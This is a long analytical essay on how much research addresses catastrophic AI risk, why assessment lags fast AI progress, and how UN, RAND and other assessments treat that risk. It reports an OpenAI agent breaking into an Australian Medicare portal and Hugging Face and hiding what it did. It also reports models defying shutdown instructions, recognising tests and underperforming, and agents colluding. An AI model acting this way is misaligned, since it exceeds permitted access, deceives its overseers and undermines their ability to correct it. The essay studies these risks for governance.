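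Nuclear war has no group of its own, although researchers have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. Most research on it cites different works and seldom uses the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, so the method mostly misses it, and the lack of a group doesn't mean the subject is neglected. The same probably applies to AI. An engineer who tests whether a model can deceive its operators may present the work at a machine-learning conference without ever writing "existential risk", and the method would miss it.

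Governance made up a larger share of the literature between 2000 and 2010 than it does now. But the most common subject in the governance group is solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, so the decline is weak evidence about research on how to regulate AI.

In 2020 the number of documents on pandemics rose, while every other group stagnated or shrank. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers may have moved to Covid-19 from other risks. If so, attention to one danger can crowd out work on another, at least in a small field during an emergency. There is no sign in these data of AI having the same effect.

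### How many people work on it

One person estimated in September 2025 that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, counting two people who work half their time on safety as one. About 600 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400 in total, including 300 in technical research. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then guessed how many people worked on safety.

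Many critics thought the total was too low. It covers people at organisations that focus on safety, so it misses most academics who work on the subject elsewhere, and it leaves out several Chinese groups. The estimate includes 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. The conference data support this criticism, since more than four-fifths of the safety papers in 2026 had no known link to a safety organisation or funder.

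Others said parts of the estimate were too high. It counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work bore on the governance of highly advanced AI. It also listed one organisation, Apart Research, twice. Corrections of this size barely change the total, but including the missing academics could change it substantially. Looser estimates put the field at a few thousand people.

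The number of safety researchers at AI companies depends heavily on the definition used. The estimate lists 90 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Arb Research counts more than 500 people at AI companies as working "in some sense" on alignment, because it includes the teams that adjust a trained model's behaviour before release. Those teams teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to be polite and follow instructions. On either definition, safety staff are a small part of the workforce. Arb Research put the safety team at less than 5% of all staff for five large companies, and at less than 1% in the lowest case.

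Growth in staff is also uncertain. Going from 300 to 600 technical researchers in three years implies growth of about 26% a year, but the later estimate included more organisations, some of which already existed in 2022. It also used each organisation's present size for all earlier years, so it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. Even so, staff clearly grew much more slowly than conference papers on safety, which increased more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025. This gap fits the evidence that most new authors came from outside the specialist organisations.

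### Public institutes and funding

Governments now employ some of these researchers, although few government AI institutes existed before 2023. The 2025 estimate lists 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together about an eighth of the total. UK AISI (2025) announced ten papers for that year's NeurIPS conference, on subjects from safeguards against misuse to loss of control. But papers are a poor measure of a government institute's work, because its tests and advice to ministers may never appear at a conference.

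There is no reliable total for funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of donors, reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to donate $20–40 million. The planned donations may not all be made, and if one donor gives through another, the same money could be counted twice.

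The largest gap in these figures is the unpublished grants of Coefficient Giving, the funder that conference papers acknowledge most often. It gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not establish how much of the unpublished part went to AI safety. The figures also leave out company budgets and government spending. They show that private funding was growing quickly, but not whether the field receives $300 million a year or several times that.

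### Which claims the counts support

The claim that little research exists was easy to defend in 2019, when three conferences accepted nine safety papers. It is no longer true of AI safety as a whole, though it may still be true of particular subjects, such as biological risk, which had three conference papers in eight years. But a subject with almost no conference papers can be active elsewhere, as control is. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply one definition to conferences, journals, preprints and policy reports, and have people check a sample of the results.

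The counts best support the claim that catastrophic risk makes up a small share of AI research, though that share is growing. Even on the widest definition of safety in the three-conference data, more than 90% of accepted papers in 2026 were about something else. The narrowest set of topics accounts for 0.2% of papers over the whole period. If those topics made up the same proportion of safety papers in 2026, their share of all papers that year was about 0.45%.

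Neglectedness depends on expected harm as well as effort. The forecasting tournaments described earlier imply between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths by 2030 from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Divided among 1,100 full-time workers, that is between about 73 and 2,500 expected deaths per worker, a 35-fold range. A better count of workers would change both figures but not the ratio between them. If there are three times as many workers, for example, both figures fall by two-thirds.

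Comparisons with other problems also need care. Britain's estimated 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023 include far more than research, so they are not a fair benchmark for the 1,100 people in AI safety. A fair comparison would be between AI safety researchers and those working on pandemics or nuclear war, with expected harm measured in the same way for each problem. It would also need evidence of what an additional researcher achieves, which a headcount does not provide.

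None of these counts can show whether decision-makers have research they can use, because a paper that changes a law counts the same as one nobody reads. Investigators could start from particular decisions, such as whether a company chose to release a model or how California revised its legal definitions. They could then trace which studies the people involved consulted, which questions those studies left open, and whether any of the studies changed the outcome.

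## Why assessment falls behind fast-moving technologies

A study can answer a minister's question but arrive too late, because developers have released new models in the meantime. Writers on technology policy call this the pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma or the evidence dilemma. The problems these terms describe overlap, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Three names for being late

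Larry Downes explained the pacing problem in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*: technology grows exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Faster institutions or slower technology would therefore ease the problem.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are visible, the technology is hard to change. For example, a city could easily have restricted cars in 1900, but nobody could have predicted their effects on its air and suburbs. By 1960 those effects were plain, but millions of people lived where they could not get to work without a car.

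The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma can each occur without the other, although Adam Thierer, a policy researcher, argued in 2018 that the dilemma merely restates the pacing problem with more stress on its social causes. Cars changed slowly enough for any legislature to keep up, yet they still became hard to control. A phone app that its developer updates every week may change too fast for a regulator to keep up, but the regulator can still order its withdrawal in a day.

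The evidence dilemma is that policymakers need evidence to act well, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The United Nations (2026) described it in these terms when its scientific panel on AI published its first report. The dilemma also arises without new technology, as when an official must decide whether to evacuate a town near a volcano that shows signs of erupting.

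Suppose a country's schools adopt an AI tutor. The developer replaces the underlying model every four months, but the education ministry takes a year to review each one, so it always reports on a tutor that pupils no longer use. This delay is known as the pacing problem. The Collingridge dilemma would arise even if the developer never changed the model. After ten years, researchers find that children who learned with the tutor write badly on their own, but by then schools have cut teaching posts and thrown out their textbooks. The evidence dilemma arises earlier, in the second year, when a small trial has found weak evidence of a problem with writing and the ministry must either act on it or wait three years for the results of a larger trial.

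The ministry could solve its pacing problem by reviewing each model within a month, but a one-month review could not detect harm to the pupils' writing, because that harm takes years to develop.

### What a year's delay costs

How much delay matters depends on how quickly AI changes. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 scientists and other experts, cites a study that found the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

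If the length of tasks that AI systems can do doubles every *d* months, an assessment based on data *t* months old understates current task lengths by a factor of 2^(t/d). For year-old data, the factor is about 3.3 if the length doubles every seven months and 8 if it doubles every four. If the assessment reports that the best systems can do two-hour tasks, the best current systems can do tasks that take about 6.5 to 16 hours.

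| Age of the data | Factor if length doubles every 7 months | Factor if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 |

The data keep ageing after publication. Suppose a panel reports once a year, using data that are four months old on the day it publishes. The task lengths in its report are too short by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on that day, and by a factor of 5 to 16 just before the next edition, when the data are 16 months old.

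These figures apply to the length of software tasks. A system that can do programming tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and the trend may not continue. Old assessments of what AI can do also tend to be too reassuring, because findings that a model cannot do something go out of date faster than findings that it can. If testers showed a year ago that a model could find serious flaws in software, today's leading models can probably do it too, but a finding that it could not may already be wrong.

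According to the United Nations panel, the best published score on the first three difficulty levels of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% by spring 2026. An adviser who wrote in early 2025 that AI failed four out of five such problems would have been right, but a minister who relied on that advice in mid-2026 would have been badly misinformed, because the best score by then meant failing only about one in eight.

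### Six obstacles to measurement

Publishing faster would help only if the measurements were sound. The United Nations panel lists six obstacles to measuring AI, beginning with access to information. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. They largely design their own safety tests, and apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share. Makers of drugs and aircraft, by contrast, must submit to standardised independent assessment. Outside teams that cannot get access to a model before its release also start work later, which adds to the delays described above.

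Models can also memorise the answers to published tests. Suppose a model can solve half the problems of a certain kind, and 300 of the 1,000 questions on a test were in its training data with their answers. It gets those 300 right and half of the other 700, so it scores 65%, even though it would solve only half of new problems. Test designers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, but outsiders then find it harder to check whether the questions are good.

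Many tests have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctorate-level science questions, the best models answer about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 95% will usually score between 92% and 98%. A single run can't reliably distinguish it from one with a true rate of 97%, even though the weaker model makes about two-thirds more mistakes.

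Some models also make assessment harder by recognising tests and giving misleading information about their knowledge, plans or abilities. A model that does both may perform worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person instructed it to. Testers therefore learn less from a reassuring result than from an alarming one.

Finally, AI agents are hard to test because they use tools and work for long periods without supervision. When several agents interact, they may also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, which tests of single agents will not reveal. Longer tasks also make testing more expensive. Suppose testers compare AI with people by paying one skilled person to do each of 50 two-hour tasks, for a total of 100 hours. A year later, the same comparison with tasks long enough to challenge the newest systems would take between 330 and 800 hours.

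Only some of these obstacles come from speed. If every developer stopped improving its models, testers could write harder tests that stayed hard, and methods for testing agents would have time to catch up. But companies would still hold most of the data, and models would still have seen the answers to published tests. Researchers would have longer to study models' misleading behaviour and their ability to recognise tests, but a pause would not remove either problem.

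The panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes three responses. Testers can replace fixed quizzes with realistic environments in which AI systems carry out tasks, but these cost more to build, and few organisations have invested enough in them. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty inside a model, but outsiders usually don't get deep enough access to companies' models to do this. Developers can monitor how people use a model after its release. However, there is no common standard for doing this while protecting users' privacy, and developers cannot monitor models that people download and run themselves.

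### The Medicare portal incident

Governments can be as slow to learn what AI systems do in practice as they are to learn test results. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not know for almost three months. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in Information Age magazine, summarises documents that a minister later gave to parliament, which show the delay step by step.

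OpenAI was running an agent on research questions about many subjects, using an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

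| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
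| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

The usual figure for the delay before OpenAI's notice is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count starts on 18 June, the US date of the access. In Australia it was about four or five in the morning on 19 June, which makes the delay 83 days. At the growth rates above, the length of software tasks that leading systems could do would have grown by 30% to 60% in that time.

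It seems that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the intrusion for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only because its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July, which led it to search the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Speed and scale probably explain part of the delay, since no security team can read billions of records by hand.

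They explain much less of the next 43 days. OpenAI notified Services Australia 29 days after the incident was on record, by writing to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. After they saw the email, another eight days passed before the Prime Minister's office heard about it. Some of this time went on necessary checks, but much of it was ordinary administrative delay.

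In its first notice, an email of 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials such as passwords and keys. But its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An official who acted on the email alone would have underestimated the problem.

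On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the reports appeared to cover the Medicare incident. For security reasons, OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on what it calls a "Slow Track". On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

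If the law had required OpenAI to notify the agency within three days of recording the incident, the notice would have arrived after 57 days instead of 83. Australia has moved toward such a duty but has not yet created one. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that asked officials to consider reporting deadlines. The review set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

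A single incident can't show how long such delays usually last. This delay may well have been shorter than most, because incidents that no one has discovered yet have no end date and so are left out of any average.

### Are slow-moving risks better studied?

If speed were the main reason for poor assessment, researchers should have studied slow-moving risks well. Climate change is a good test because global temperatures rise by a few tenths of a degree per decade, most of the data are public, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed the research since 1988.

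Even so, the most dangerous part of the range has received comparatively little attention. In 2021 a team led by Florian Jehn found that IPCC reports mentioned warming of 3°C or more less often than its probability warranted. Counting mentions is a crude method, since a single chapter on 4°C may be worth more than 50 passing references to 2°C. But in *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues also argued that catastrophic climate outcomes were dangerously underexplored. The causes they pointed to are unrelated to how quickly the climate changes: international targets that steer research towards 1.5°C and 2°C, scientists' reluctance to seem alarmist, and the difficulty of tracing how one harm leads to another.

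Nuclear war is another slow-moving case. Governments have modernised their weapons, but the basic danger of a large exchange has existed since the 1950s. Scientists did not work out until the early 1980s, almost four decades after Hiroshima, that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause famine far from any target. In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of the subject since the 1980s. The lack of a nuclear group in the survey by Jehn and colleagues is weaker evidence of neglect, because it partly reflects that literature's different vocabulary. Still, governments had decades to study the worst consequences of nuclear war, but for much of that time they did not do so together.

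Assessment kept up with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, when the technique was new and spreading quickly, a group of leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the conditions for resuming them. In June 1976, about two years after the call for a moratorium, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, issued guidelines.

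The biologists managed this partly by keeping their agenda narrow. They concentrated on whether modified organisms might escape from laboratories and how to contain them, and matched the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of the experiment. They largely left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people for others to consider. The narrow agenda made agreement possible, but even an early assessment can miss the uses that later cause the most concern.

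| Risk | Pace of change | Main assessor | Data | State of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end warming | Slow | IPCC | Mostly public | Regular, but with too little on the worst outcomes |
| Nuclear war | Slow | No permanent international body | Partly secret | Occasional |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Fast | National Institutes of Health | Mostly held by publicly funded scientists | Early but narrow |
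| Frontier AI | Very fast | Several new bodies with limited access | Mostly held by companies | Often out of date |

The comparison shows that a slow-moving technology can still be assessed badly and that a fast-moving one can sometimes be assessed early, but speed may still make assessment harder. The 1974 moratorium slowed the riskiest experiments while scientists worked out the rules, so people who blame the pace of AI can cite recombinant DNA as support. The biologists also faced far less commercial pressure, because the biotechnology industry barely existed.

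### Rival explanations

An alternative explanation to speed is that no institution is responsible for assessment. The National Institutes of Health could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, and no international body has similar power over AI companies. The United Nations panel describes the institutions needed for independent assessment of AI as "embryonic" and reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. But making an institution responsible is not enough. The IPCC has had a clear assignment for decades and still gave high-end warming too little attention. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute when the Medicare incident happened, but the institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email because the notice went elsewhere.

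Secrecy better explains some of the gaps. Without OpenAI's records, the Australian government could not have reconstructed what the agent had tried before it got into the portal. Military secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about nuclear war plans. But secrecy cannot explain the neglect of high-end warming, because researchers can download most of the data they need to study it.

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. These models help show how much secrecy hinders assessment. Outsiders can run and inspect them, but cannot see how everyone else uses them. They also usually lack the training data, which they would need to check whether it contained the test answers. Secrecy makes assessment slower and less reliable, but even with full access, outsiders would still face the problems of easy tests and models that can detect tests.

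Assessment also falls behind because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability. The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the risk is low. For example, no country has used nuclear weapons in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the annual risk had been constant, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3.6% a year. At 3.6% a year, the chance of nuclear war within a century would be 97%, so the record alone is compatible with anything from a negligible risk to near certainty over that period.

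The problem is worse for AI. Five years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual probabilities above 45%, and that assumes the risk is constant. But developers replace their leading models within months, so this year's record is weak evidence about next year's systems.

Researchers can sometimes assess a risk without past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation in recorded history, yet astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide and calculated their orbits. They could do this because the laws of motion are well understood, NASA has the task of searching, and the asteroids do not change during the search. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

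Governments may also have lost the ability to assess technology. The usual example is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to give its members independent technical advice and stopped funding in 1995. The office published about 750 studies on subjects from genetics to energy. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) warned that the effects that could not be calculated were at least as important as the ones that could. The discovery of a possible nuclear winter a few years later supported that warning.

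Congress has had less in-house advice since then, which may help explain why American legislators were poorly prepared for modern AI. But the closure can't explain similar difficulties in other countries. The British and German parliaments still have technology-assessment offices, and the United Nations panel says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change. Reopening the American office in its old form also wouldn't solve the problem of delay. If its staff took 18 months to complete a study, leading AI systems could by then do software tasks six to 23 times as long as those they could do when the study began. For urgent decisions, staff who could question a company's test results within a week would be more useful than a long study, although Congress might want both.

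### How speed multiplies delay

Speed therefore does little to explain why delays occur, but it helps explain why they do so much damage when assessing AI. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises by less than 1% a year, so the IPCC can spend several years on an assessment without its basic measurements becoming misleading. For AI software tasks, a one-year delay leaves measurements off by a factor of 3.3 to 8. An institution that worked quickly enough for climate science could therefore be too slow to assess AI.

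In the formula 2^(t/d), the error depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. With a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 8. It falls to 2.8 if assessors halve the delay to six months, or if AI progress slows so that the doubling time is eight months. A government that cannot or will not slow the technology can therefore get the same improvement in accuracy by getting its information twice as fast.

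Slower AI progress would also give researchers more time to learn how to interpret models and to observe harms that develop gradually, whereas quicker reporting helps only once someone has something to report. Neither measure would stop researchers from avoiding certain questions, as climate researchers did with high-end warming. An assessor with perfect, current data on AI could still spend the whole budget on the risks that are easiest to measure.

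## How international assessments evaluate catastrophic AI risk

Whoever commissions an assessment usually decides which risks it covers. A private foundation, the US Congress, a group of governments and the United Nations have each commissioned work on catastrophic AI risk, and many of the differences between the results stem from the instructions they gave.

### Who asked, and for what

The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm paid for one of the first international assessments to cover catastrophic AI risk, *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020). In it, Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp mapped the treaties and institutions that deal with eight hazards and two wider drivers of risk. They asked who governs each risk, not how likely it is. They found many rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics, although they often doubted that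 the rules worked. For catastrophic uses of AI, they found mostly gaps. The report is now of historical interest because it predates the European Union's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention on AI and the UN's scientific panel.

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required a national assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) reviews research on six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, partly because of AI. It treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or severe, but it also considered damage to social and economic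 systems and the loss of human control. The act requires a new report only every ten years, and RAND's account of AI is already two years old.

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government (2024), an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations oversaw the first edition, which appeared in May 2024. The 2026 edition reviews published research on general-purpose AI, including documents from the companies that build it. It does not cover specialised systems, such as one that steers a missile. Bengio and colleagues found only early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require.

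The UN General Assembly ordered the broadest of these assessments. It set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026. The panel first met in March and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report draws on existing research in seven domains, from the economy to child safety. The panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

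The Global Challenges Foundation still commissions its own assessments. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* lists AI alongside climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids, and discusses AI mainly in terms of its use in military decisions.

### From warning signs to catastrophe

The United Nations report describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Novices could use it for attacks they could not carry out alone, or people could lose control of AI agents. The panel's evidence for loss of control comes largely from laboratory experiments in which models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These experiments are good evidence that a model can behave this way under the conditions the researchers set up, but it is hard to infer from them how often a model would do so in ordinary use or whether it would succeed.

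The panel also points to AI's growing role in AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents beat human researchers when the tasks took up to two hours but did worse when they took eight. Newer models have since come out, so the panel treats these results as a minimum. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the panel warns that this would make loss of control more likely. It does not estimate how soon the loop might start or how fast it would run.

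The panel gives no probability, no estimate of deaths and no threshold for "catastrophic", so a civil-defence agency reading its assessment would not know whether to prepare for thousands of deaths or billions. The panel also lists bias, deception and flattery alongside loss of control of powerful AI as prominent alignment risks, without ranking them.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a short brief on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and summarised it in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that the three conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal,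 the capability and the opportunity) had come together in a real system.

This does not reverse his February report, because the two findings concern different degrees of danger. In February, Bengio and colleagues asked whether AI systems could undermine human control on a scale that threatens society. In July, people stopped the agents, and nobody died. The incident is strong evidence that the three conditions can occur together outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with more capable systems.

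The panel offers two explanations. One is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which it considers more serious, is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This is consistent with the second explanation, but it does not show that the agents wanted power.

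### Risks outside the mandate

An assessment can miss a danger that falls outside its mandate. The United Nations General Assembly limited its AI panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel's report leaves out autonomous weapons and malicious military uses of chemistry and biology. The panel could study a terrorist group's use of AI to design a pathogen but not a state weapons laboratory's, even though the resulting epidemics might be identical. It also has no mandate to assess whether AI in a missile-warning system could start a nuclear war by mistake.

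The panel states this limit, so a careful reader will not assume that the risks it leaves out are small. But a government that relied on the panel alone would have no advice on some of the most direct ways AI could cause mass death. The Global Challenges Foundation does cover military decision-making, and RAND considers how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war.

### When missing evidence looks like safety

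Readers can mistake a lack of evidence for a low risk even when the assessors have warned them. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out the full effect of ice sheets flowing faster into the ocean because the published research gave no basis for estimating it. The IPCC explained this, but a planner who looked only at the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. In its next assessment, in 2013, the top of the range was 98 centimetres.

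National risk registers can mislead in the same way. The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register describes 89 acute risks, such as pandemics and power cuts, and rates the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst-case scenario for each. It treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one that develops over time, and gives it no such rating. An official who ranks the rated risks will find a pandemic near the top and no entry for AI, although the government never judged AI to be less dangerous.

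The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2025) is similar. It presents a survey of more than 1,100 people about 28 risks, one of which covers AI and other frontier technologies. But the survey measures concern rather than probability, and this category is too broad to single out mass death. Neither document therefore provides an estimate of catastrophic AI risk, although both include AI.

The United Nations panel handles missing evidence more carefully. Its report has a section on questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence, including how far AI helps people outside governments to use biological and chemical weapons. Studies suggest that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to make and use engineered organisms, but the panel concludes that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, are poorly understood. A government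 could reasonably keep preparing for such an attack after reading this, whereas a low score in a register might have led it to stop.

Other gaps on the list include AI's effects on jobs, its environmental harm, its supply chain and whether governance works. Loss of control is missing, even though the panel calls it an unsolved problem elsewhere in the report. The list gives only examples, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the panel considers the problem settled. It is still a weakness, because research funders would look to this section for questions to support.

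The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addresses loss of control directly in its September brief. It does not predict a severe case, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

It is a mistake to treat a lack of proof that something is safe as evidence that it is dangerous. In a United Nations press release of 1 July, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, but scientists can't guarantee that for most technologies. Observed cases of AI systems breaking instructions and deceiving people are better grounds for concern, because researchers would see fewer of them if the systems were easy to control.

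### Evidence from the companies under assessment

A week after the panel's report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the panel warns against letting developers test their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

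In its section on AI and cyberattacks, the United Nations report says new models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The report cites an announcement by Anthropic, which built the leading model, and a post by Mozilla, which used that model to find flaws in the Firefox browser. This evidence is better than a company's description of its own safety because outsiders can confirm that a flaw exists, though they cannot easily check how many attempts failed or how much help people gave the model.

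The panel also seems to have accepted some numbers without checking them. It says the number of security flaws found in Firefox each month rose by 1,000%, from 20–30 fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Those figures imply an increase of between about 1,300% and 2,000%. The mistake understates the increase, but recalculating the percentage would have caught it.

Some of the evidence that Tucker and colleagues object to is more independent than the rest. The estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months comes from METR, which doesn't sell AI models. METR does depend on AI companies for early access to some models, so the critics' term "developer-adjacent" is fair. But its figures deserve more trust than a company's figures about its own product.

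None of the five assessments fully avoids this problem, because companies hold most of the data. Bengio and colleagues deal with it best by warning readers that companies may withhold important information. Incidents can provide evidence outside the developer's control, because the victim also keeps records. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

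### What consensus wording leaves out

If ten members of a 40-person panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the other 30 put it at 0.1%, the average is about 2.6%, which nobody on the panel believes. The median is 0.1%, which doesn't reflect the ten higher estimates. All 40 could sign a sentence saying that catastrophe "is possible", but a minister reading it would learn nothing about their disagreement.

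The UN panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues argue that this obscures the disputes readers need to see. They want the panel to set out competing views and attach a level of confidence to each finding. The IPCC does this with fixed terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The UN panel instead writes that something "may" happen, which could mean a probability of 1% or 90%.

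The criticism does not apply to some parts of the United Nations report. On the economy, the panel compares forecasts ranging from productivity gains of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold and wages collapse. It also contrasts American data, which show worse outcomes for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, with Danish data, which show almost no effect.

There is no such comparison for loss of control. The panel writes that the risk grows significantly as AI systems gain more autonomy, but does not say whether any of its 40 members disagreed. Yet at an event in New York on 21 September, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes two other members who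 were uneasy about recent warnings of extinction. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, complained that people talk about AI risk as if either everyone will die or the risk hardly matters.

Consensus wording can hide both extreme risks and doubts about them. When the report came out in July, Ressa said in the United Nations press release that the risks to "our species" were too high, but the report does not estimate that risk. The *International AI Safety Report* is more useful on this question because it records that experts disagree about whether loss of control could lead to human extinction. Bengio chairs both bodies, one of them with Ressa, so the difference probably comes from how the bodies work rather than from his beliefs.

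### Rules on paper

An assessor who counts laws may overestimate the protection they provide. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly expanded a huge biological weapons programme. A map of treaties from that time would have shown a ban in force. Rhodes and Kemp partly guarded against this error by questioning whether the rules they mapped were effective.

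The United Nations panel found more than 40 types of governance instruments for AI, including laws, technical standards and voluntary promises by companies. Few have any measure of their real-world effect. Some have no measurement at all, and others count only inputs, such as the amount invested or the number of training programmes. The panel lists the effectiveness of governance as an evidence gap and plans a brief on it. It nevertheless calls the existing instruments insufficient, though it has little evidence for that judgment.

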